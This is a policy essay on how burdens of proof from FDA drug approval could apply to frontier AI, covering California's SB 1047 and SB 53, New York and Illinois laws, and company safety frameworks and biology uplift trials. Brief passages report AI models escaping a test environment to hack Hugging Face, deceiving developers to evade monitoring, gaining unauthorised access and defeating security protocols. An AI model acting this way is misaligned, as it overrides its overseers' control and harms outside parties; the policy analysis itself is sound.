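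Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. In a 1978 study, the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain. They found that between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That suggests the American law caused only part of the decline.

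Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker than his count of the missing drugs. He inferred the benefits from what doctors bought, which assumes that doctors could eventually tell in ordinary practice which drugs worked. Many patients get better without treatment, and Congress had required controlled trials because doctors can't tell from everyday experience whether a drug caused a recovery. FDA's review of older drugs found that roughly three in ten were ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades.

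The drug lag also spared Americans some harm. FDA never approved practolol, a heart drug that British doctors began prescribing in 1970. The drug damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it from general use.

Congress eventually reduced the delays without shifting the burden of proof. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let FDA hire more reviewers, who work to deadlines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that FDA was completing its reviews faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. The faster pace may have reduced safety, since the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems.

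FDA also varies how much certainty it requires. Under the draft guide, it accepts more doubt about whether a drug works when the disease is fatal and has no treatment, because wrongly rejecting the drug would do so much harm. The earlier formula for restricting a model works the same way. A regulator of frontier models who considered only the dangers would apply a stricter rule than FDA does.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

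Several writers have proposed placing a similar burden on developers of frontier models. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers show they keep each major risk below a limit set by a regulator. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It cites nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

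Developers could offer evidence of how a model behaves in tests, what is happening inside it and how they trained it, along with evidence about their security and emergency planning. But Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

*Certified Safe* describes how approval might work, based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. As with drugs, the two sides would agree on the tests before anyone knew the results, so the developer couldn't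 choose the most flattering test afterwards.

The FDA's other safeguards could also apply to AI. A developer could register each dangerous-capability test before running it, state how much elicitation it planned, and afterward give the regulator the full record of the model's answers. Without registration, a developer could run a test five times, changing the instructions slightly each time, and submit only the run in which the model scored lowest.

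The comparison has other limits. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, who has also written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell warned against simply copying drug approval. The regulated product is hard to define when developers keep updating a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some possible harms, and harm may spread far beyond the people who chose to use the model. Carpenter and Ezell expected better tests and experience with milder rules to make approval more workable over time.

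*Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more optimistic. It draws on the FDA's oversight of medical devices as well as drugs, and recommends continuing checks throughout a model's life, funded by industry fees. Such checks would partly address the worry about updates, but would need far more staff than a single review.

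The timing of approval also matters, because an AI model can do harm before it is sold. A drug can do little harm until somebody takes it, so control over human trials and sales covers nearly all the danger. But a developer can run an unapproved model inside its own company, and thieves can steal one that was never for sale. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among its main difficulties, which is one reason it would require permission before training. FDA can also order a drug off the market, whereas no agency can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

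A more basic difference is the incentive to test carefully. A company that must prove its drug works has good reason to run the trial well, because a careless trial will probably miss the effect. A developer who must prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability has the opposite incentive, because a careless test will probably find nothing.

Drug regulators face this problem in trials that try to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. FDA notes in the draft guide that if patients do equally well on both, either both drugs worked or neither did. The company must therefore have good reason to believe that the old drug worked under the conditions of the trial. An AI regulator could similarly ask the developer to run its test on a second model known to have the dangerous ability. If the test missed the ability in that model, the regulator would disregard a clean result for the new one.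 Somebody would first have to obtain or build such a model and keep it secure.

### Does the burden amount to a ban?

The most common objection to all these proposals is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. A drug treats a particular disease at a particular dose, but people can ask a model for almost anything, and no set of tests covers every request. Critics argue that requiring developers to supply a proof nobody knows how to produce before they release a model amounts to a ban. Some campaigners would welcome a ban, and a bill before Congress would explicitly ban superintelligence.

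Supporters reply that the duty is to produce evidence that meets a stated standard, and that no drug company proves its product harmless either. The FDA's draft guide says that all drugs have adverse effects, and treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when patients use it as the label directs. A company that fails to win approval can keep working on the drug under supervision and apply again.

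This reply is correct about burdens of proof in general, but whether a particular rule amounts to a ban depends on its standard of proof. In the earlier example, where 10% of models were dangerous, a developer could win approval under a 5% threshold with a test that catches about 57% of dangerous models. If the limit is instead the illustrative 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, and one dangerous model in 100 would lead to a biological attack, the probability that the model is dangerous must be below 0.1%, and the test must catch more than 99% of dangerous models.

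A developer can't demonstrate that catch rate by experiment, because it would need hundreds of dangerous models to try the test on. It could add other evidence, such as evidence that its safeguards would stop most attackers even if the model had the ability, and combine everything in a safety case. Each part of that case would need its own support, and the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give a number that nobody can check directly. With the testing methods Wasil and colleagues describe, a strict reading of their limit would keep most frontier models off the market, so the critics are right about that standard.

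Congress avoided this difficulty with drugs by specifying what kind of study a company must run. Researchers already knew how to run controlled trials in 1962, so companies could do the required studies, even if many of their drugs would fail them. A legislature could likewise require developers to run named tests, with a minimum amount of elicitation and proof that the tests detect what they are meant to. Such a rule would permit releases that later turn out to be mistakes, as drug approval does. It would also need revising as methods improve, much more often than drug law. The two-trial standard lasted for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

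## California's path from a vetoed safety bill to a duty to disclose

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test frontier models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it but largely lets them decide how much testing to do. California's choice matters well beyond the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

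### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a protocol for testing whether it could cause "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

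Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

This was still far from drug approval, because the developer would have judged its own results and released the model without anyone's permission. SB 1047 put the burden of production on the company but left the burden of persuasion with the state's attorney general, who would have had to convince a court that the company had broken the law. Amendments in August 2024 made the attorney general's task harder by replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and by reserving the largest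 penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Those penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a repeat.

### Newsom's call for evidence

Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening against the state bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Small, specialised models could escape the rules despite being just as dangerous, he argued, while large ones would face strict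 standards even for basic tasks. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

The objection to regulating models by size had some merit. Critics cited by the Carnegie Endowment warned that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine models and miss smaller ones that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training.

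The call for evidence was a weaker reason to reject this bill because the bill would have produced some evidence. Its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule. But it also required developers to test their models, keep records and hire an auditor, which are process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is limited. Newsom could not approve only the process rules, because a California governor can veto individual items only in spending bills. He could have asked for a new bill containing only those rules, and SB 53 later adopted some of them.

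### "Trust but verify"

Newsom instead asked a group of academics to study the question. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published it in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Rishi Bommasani had also led the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised.

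The California report defined evidence broadly, including predictions, simulations, lessons from other industries, and tests in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, as well as observed harm. Under that definition, a legislature can have good evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. The report cited the history of the tobacco and oil industries as a reason for more disclosure. Researchers inside those companies understood the dangers of smoking and of burning fossil fuels long before the public had access to their findings.

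The report proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The state would let developers design their own safety practices, because they know most about their models, and would give outsiders ways to check what the companies say. The report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and pre-release tests, that outside evaluators assess models with some protection from lawsuits over that work, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

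Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which he expanded along these lines. The bill then lost most of its checks on developers. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, and another would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a proposal to let the attorney general update the law's definitions was also dropped. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, and several business groups opposed it.

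### SB 53, duty by duty

Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The bill Newsom vetoed used the same computing threshold. If a company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year, the company is a "large frontier developer". Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face the law's fines. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

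The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

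A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

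When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must keep the full version for five years. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as what the model is for.

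Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow because all but one of its categories require actual harm. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, and a loss of control only if someone is killed or hurt. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Even then, the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not have occurred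 in a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee sues over, say, her dismissal and shows that retaliation was more likely than not a factor, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This whistleblower provision is the only part of SB 53 that holds a developer to a demanding standard of proof.

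The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing it. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations and so helps her less if the danger she has found doesn't involve one.

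Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about its handling of catastrophic risk. Honest and reasonable mistakes in such statements are exempt.

| Duty | Who learns something | Does it create new evidence? |
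|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | The public | Only if the company commits itself to tests |
| Transparency report | The public | No, it summarises assessments under the framework |
| Summary of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | No, it summarises assessments already made |
| Incident report | The Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Officials and managers | No |

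SB 53 also has no equivalent of section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which required DuPont to report any information pointing to a substantial risk. An AI developer that discovers a danger outside the assessments its framework provides for may not have to report it. The developer is prohibited from misleading the public about the risk, but it can often comply by saying nothing.

### How little testing would satisfy the law

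A large developer must say how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then do what it said, but the law does not specify any test, any amount of elicitation, or any result that would prevent a release. A company could therefore comply by promising a short test, running it, and truthfully reporting that it found no dangerous capability. It would not have to say in its published summary whether the test would have caught 80% of dangerous models or 30%.

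xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how low a developer might set its own standard. In August 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, it published a short risk management framework. For the risk of losing control of a model, it relied mainly on a public benchmark called MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure, and it would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that the benchmark had almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. SB 53 sets no minimum for thresholds of this kind, so a company could adopt the same one today.

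More ambitious promises carry a legal risk. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documents for the next three major releases. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not assess loss of control. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, said it is "totally up to" the companies to choose the rules.

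If the allegation is correct, the law worked in one respect, because an outsider could compare a published promise with published results and see that they didn't match. But OpenAI would have avoided the accusation by promising less. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes its reasons, though it might have to defend the change to journalists, customers and its own staff.

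The fines do little to reduce a developer's incentive to skip testing. In the earlier example, a developer gained 4 units by not testing a release worth 100 units. If the release is worth $1 billion, that gain is $40 million, while the maximum fine for breaking a promise to test is $1 million per violation. The attorney general would need to prove 40 violations, each with the maximum fine, to cancel the gain. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit might cost the developer more than the fine, but neither depends on the size of the fine California chose.

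### Models used only inside the company

The law is weakest where a developer uses a model without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company may give its own staff a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and let the model read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Nobody outside the company is in a position to notice problems with an internal model, whereas users and outside researchers may notice when a public one misbehaves.

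SB 53 is unusual in addressing internal use at all, but it leaves the main decisions to the developer. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define "extensively". Each company can choose the reading that suits it, such as how many staff use the model, how important their work is or how long they use it. The company also decides what counts as a substantial modification. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then changes slightly every day. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger an update.

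The office that receives the quarterly summaries cannot readily check them. The developer does not have to send the test data or explain its methods, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify what the developer reports. They contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

They suggest two ways to close the gap in coverage. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls that use. This would follow the risk closely, but officials would again depend on the company to report the use. The law could instead apply once an internal model has used more than a set amount of computing power, which is easier to verify but only loosely related to danger. Either trigger would work better if the developer also had to hand over the underlying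 test results.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. It became public because OpenAI disclosed it. The following month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for behavior that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would then have to look for incidents as well as report them, though only for a narrow class of incidents.

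### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators replace much of it with duties modelled on SB 53. The final law is stricter than California's in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Large developers must also register with the state every two years, so officials know which companies to question. But Kwon and Casper note that New York has no equivalent whistleblower protection, and that registration does not tell officials which internal models a company has.

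In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing the confidential reports with other states through a system that financial regulators already use. More officials would then see the evidence, but it would still be only what the companies had written.

Illinois went further in SB 315, which adds paid outside auditors to the framework and incident reports. An auditor with access to a company's records can discover that it skipped a test or misdescribed the result, which readers of a public summary usually can't. But checking whether a company followed its framework cannot make up for a framework that promised too little. And if the developer can choose the auditor it pays, a lenient one is more likely to be hired again. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the three states' laws, together with bills in Michigan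 and Massachusetts, as an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI and may yet override it.

California returned to auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations" to examine AI models, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Under AB 1405, AI auditors must join a public registry and meet standards of independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving the organisations, and the registry need not be fully running until January 2029.

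SB 813 offers developers an incentive to have their models examined by an approved organisation. If somebody later sues over harm from a model, the examination is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. A court can give a superficial audit little weight, so this is safer than the immunity in the earlier example, which made a sham test the most profitable choice. The incentive is probably too small for a company that expects a bad result, since the audit could supply evidence for a lawsuit against it. But once approved auditors exist, a developer will find it harder to claim that nobody was available to test its model.

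### The first year

The incident reports and summaries of internal risk that companies submit under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers reported or whether the confidential risk summaries contained anything useful.

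*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, assesses SB 53 after its first year and calls it a "critical first step" that should generate evidence for later policies. The study notes that the law has already inspired those in New York and Illinois. It also reports that some previously hypothetical risks were documented over the same year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

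Singer and Cuéllar, two of the study's writers, worked on the California report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 covers. A third, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties give them unusual knowledge of the law, but also some reason to be patient with it. Even so, the study's main recommendations concern verification, the part of "trust but verify" that SB 53 mostly leaves out.

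John Bailey defends the approach more firmly in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, since any named in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. It is a weaker reason not to set standards for the quality of evidence. SB 1047 did not prescribe particular tests either, yet it would have required records good enough for someone else to repeat the tests developers ran. A state could likewise let developers choose the test but make them disclose how thorough it was.

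Newsom has moved towards stricter rules. In his executive order of 18 September 2026, he cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), he told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors based inside AI companies, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch", reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). New requirements may still take time. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat them as urgent.

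## Company safety frameworks and dangers that cannot be ruled out

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In 2025 each company put extra safeguards on a model it had not shown to be dangerous, because it could not rule the danger out. By late 2026 Anthropic still kept biology safeguards on its public models, but for the most serious biological threats it no longer treated uncertainty as a reason to classify a model as dangerous.

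### Two triggers for the same test

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability the company considers dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company tests its new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must apply safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions and stronger protection against theft.

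No test directly measures whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, because no company will ask novices to make one. Staff rely on substitutes, such as virology questions or exercises in which people write a plan, and the results are often unclear. A company's safety framework therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. It can require safeguards once the tests have shown the danger, or unless the tests have ruled it out. The second rule puts the burden of persuasion on the company.

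Suppose a company calls a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of finishing some laboratory work. A trial estimates how many times the model multiplies that chance, and the margin of error gives a range around the estimate. If the danger must be shown, the company adds safeguards only when the whole range is above two. If the danger must be ruled out, the company adds them unless the whole range is below two.

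| Trial result | Danger must be shown | Danger must be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial: 1.4 times (0.7 to 2.6) | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Large trial: 1.4 times (1.2 to 1.7) | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Small trial: 3 times (1.3 to 7) | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Large trial: 3 times (2.4 to 3.8) | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Large trial, poor elicitation: 1.3 times (1.1 to 1.6), when the true figure is 3 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

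A company that must act only on a proven danger benefits from running a small, noisy trial, which is unlikely to prove one. If the company must instead install safeguards unless it can rule the danger out, it has a reason to pay for a trial precise enough to do so. This reduces the incentive to run weak tests, but it doesn't address poor elicitation, which lowers the whole estimate of the danger instead of widening the range of uncertainty.

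### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic used a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The policy then in force required staff to treat a model as over the threshold if they could not show that it was below it.

In February 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but expected that a later model might need them soon. Anthropic later said that preparing early gave it time to develop and test the safeguards before relying on them.

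The *System card* for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model, describes tests that included long virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and probing by experts. In one trial, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those with Opus 4. But acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan, and nobody knew how much of the advantage would carry over to laboratory work.

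Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that they were needed, because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests. It released the model with stronger security for the weights and with filters aimed at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

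Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI and SecureBio, an outside group, each ran biology tests on it, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging some requests for expert review. It also quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

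AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that the new system performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without classing it as High. The test results alone therefore do not explain why OpenAI took the precaution of classing the new system as High. Perhaps OpenAI had been too relaxed about o3, or perhaps it thought a system that could act on its own deserved more caution. The month after ChatGPT Agent's release, OpenAI gave the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same precautionary treatment.

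Both companies deserve credit for acting on doubt, but they could still launch their models. The safeguards were ready, and most customers don't ask about pathogens. A company would find it much harder to conclude that it can't rule out a danger if that meant keeping a finished model off the market.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models' help on written tasks carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no experience of the techniques, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the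 virus they were making was harmless.

Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, and they ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial was therefore an unusually direct check on two models that their makers had restricted as a precaution.

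Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily have been chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping human cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

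When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, so a company could not use the result to prove danger or to rule out a doubling, whichever it needed to do.

The main result is weak because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

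We can apply those figures to the earlier example, in which 10% of models are dangerous and the regulator restricts any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a harmless model would produce a null result 95% of the time. If "dangerous" means doubling the odds, a null result lowers the probability of danger only to about 7%, so the regulator should still restrict the model. If it means tripling them, the probability falls to about 3%, so the regulator should allow release.

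The trial supports even fewer conclusions about later models, which may not make the same mistakes with DNA sequences and which novices have had more practice using. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial also made the work easier in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

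High scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner with practical work, and this is the finding most likely to last. A developer could fairly cite it against anyone who infers danger from benchmarks alone. But to show that a new model is safe, the developer would need a new trial with more participants or easier tasks. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then Anthropic had released newer models than the ones they tested.

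### How Anthropic narrowed the rule

Anthropic kept its next models at ASL-3, but the decisions became harder. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that this was "a non-trivial decision" for that model in November 2025. In February 2026, he agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the level chosen for that model but argued that the process for choosing it was breaking down.

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy the same month. *Section 2*, an online summary of the first assessment under version 3.0, explains that the new policy puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports that cover all its models together.

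Anthropic now assesses its models against two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic now assumes as a precaution that its new models have reached the lower threshold, CB-1, so testers no longer need to settle the question for each one. In April 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It then treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and did the same with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. MCNAIR, which reviewed the judgment on Mythos 5.1 from outside, notes that the assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

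In May 2025, uncertainty about ASL-3 was enough for Anthropic to apply that level to Opus 4. Uncertainty has not had the same effect at the higher threshold, CB-2. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgment much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

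Anthropic has therefore narrowed the "cannot rule out" rule but remains cautious. According to gentic.news, it introduced protections against both kinds of threat for Mythos 5. It gave Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Currently, anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity filters, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser filters (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026).

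The article on gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements make staff more likely to judge that a threshold has not been crossed. That seems right wherever staff need positive evidence to declare it crossed. The article recommends intermediate warning levels, which would let uncertain evidence trigger some precautions before anyone had to reach a final verdict.

The assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November shows how hard that verdict has become to reach. Participants used the model on demanding research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as saying that graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

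The same graders never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have changed that judgment, and doubted that these tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Without a stated failing score, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied its threshold or adjusted it to fit the result.

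### Safety cases

A company that judges overall risk instead of a single ability needs some way to set out its reasoning. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An invented example for a public chatbot might contain these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, public access to this model will not meaningfully help novices to make a biological weapon |
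| Argument | Filters block most dangerous requests, and reviewers close the accounts of people who get past them |
| Evidence | Filters stopped 95% of disguised dangerous requests in one trial, and reviewers caught 80% of suspicious accounts in another |
| Scope | The filtered version on the company's own servers, excluding staff use, stolen copies and later versions |

The company has to show that its safeguards would work even if the model had the dangerous ability. It doesn't have to show that the model lacks the ability, which may be impossible. A critic can then look for the weakest step in the company's argument. Suppose people make 1,000 disguised attempts to misuse the model. The filters let 50 through, and if reviewers catch 80% of those, 10 succeed. But the company tested the filters and the reviewers separately, so the 80% may not hold for attempts that have already fooled the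 filters. If the same disguises also fool the reviewers, all 50 could succeed.

The case's scope matters just as much. It would not cover a version with looser filters for vetted biologists. That version would need its own argument about how the company chooses and supervises those biologists.

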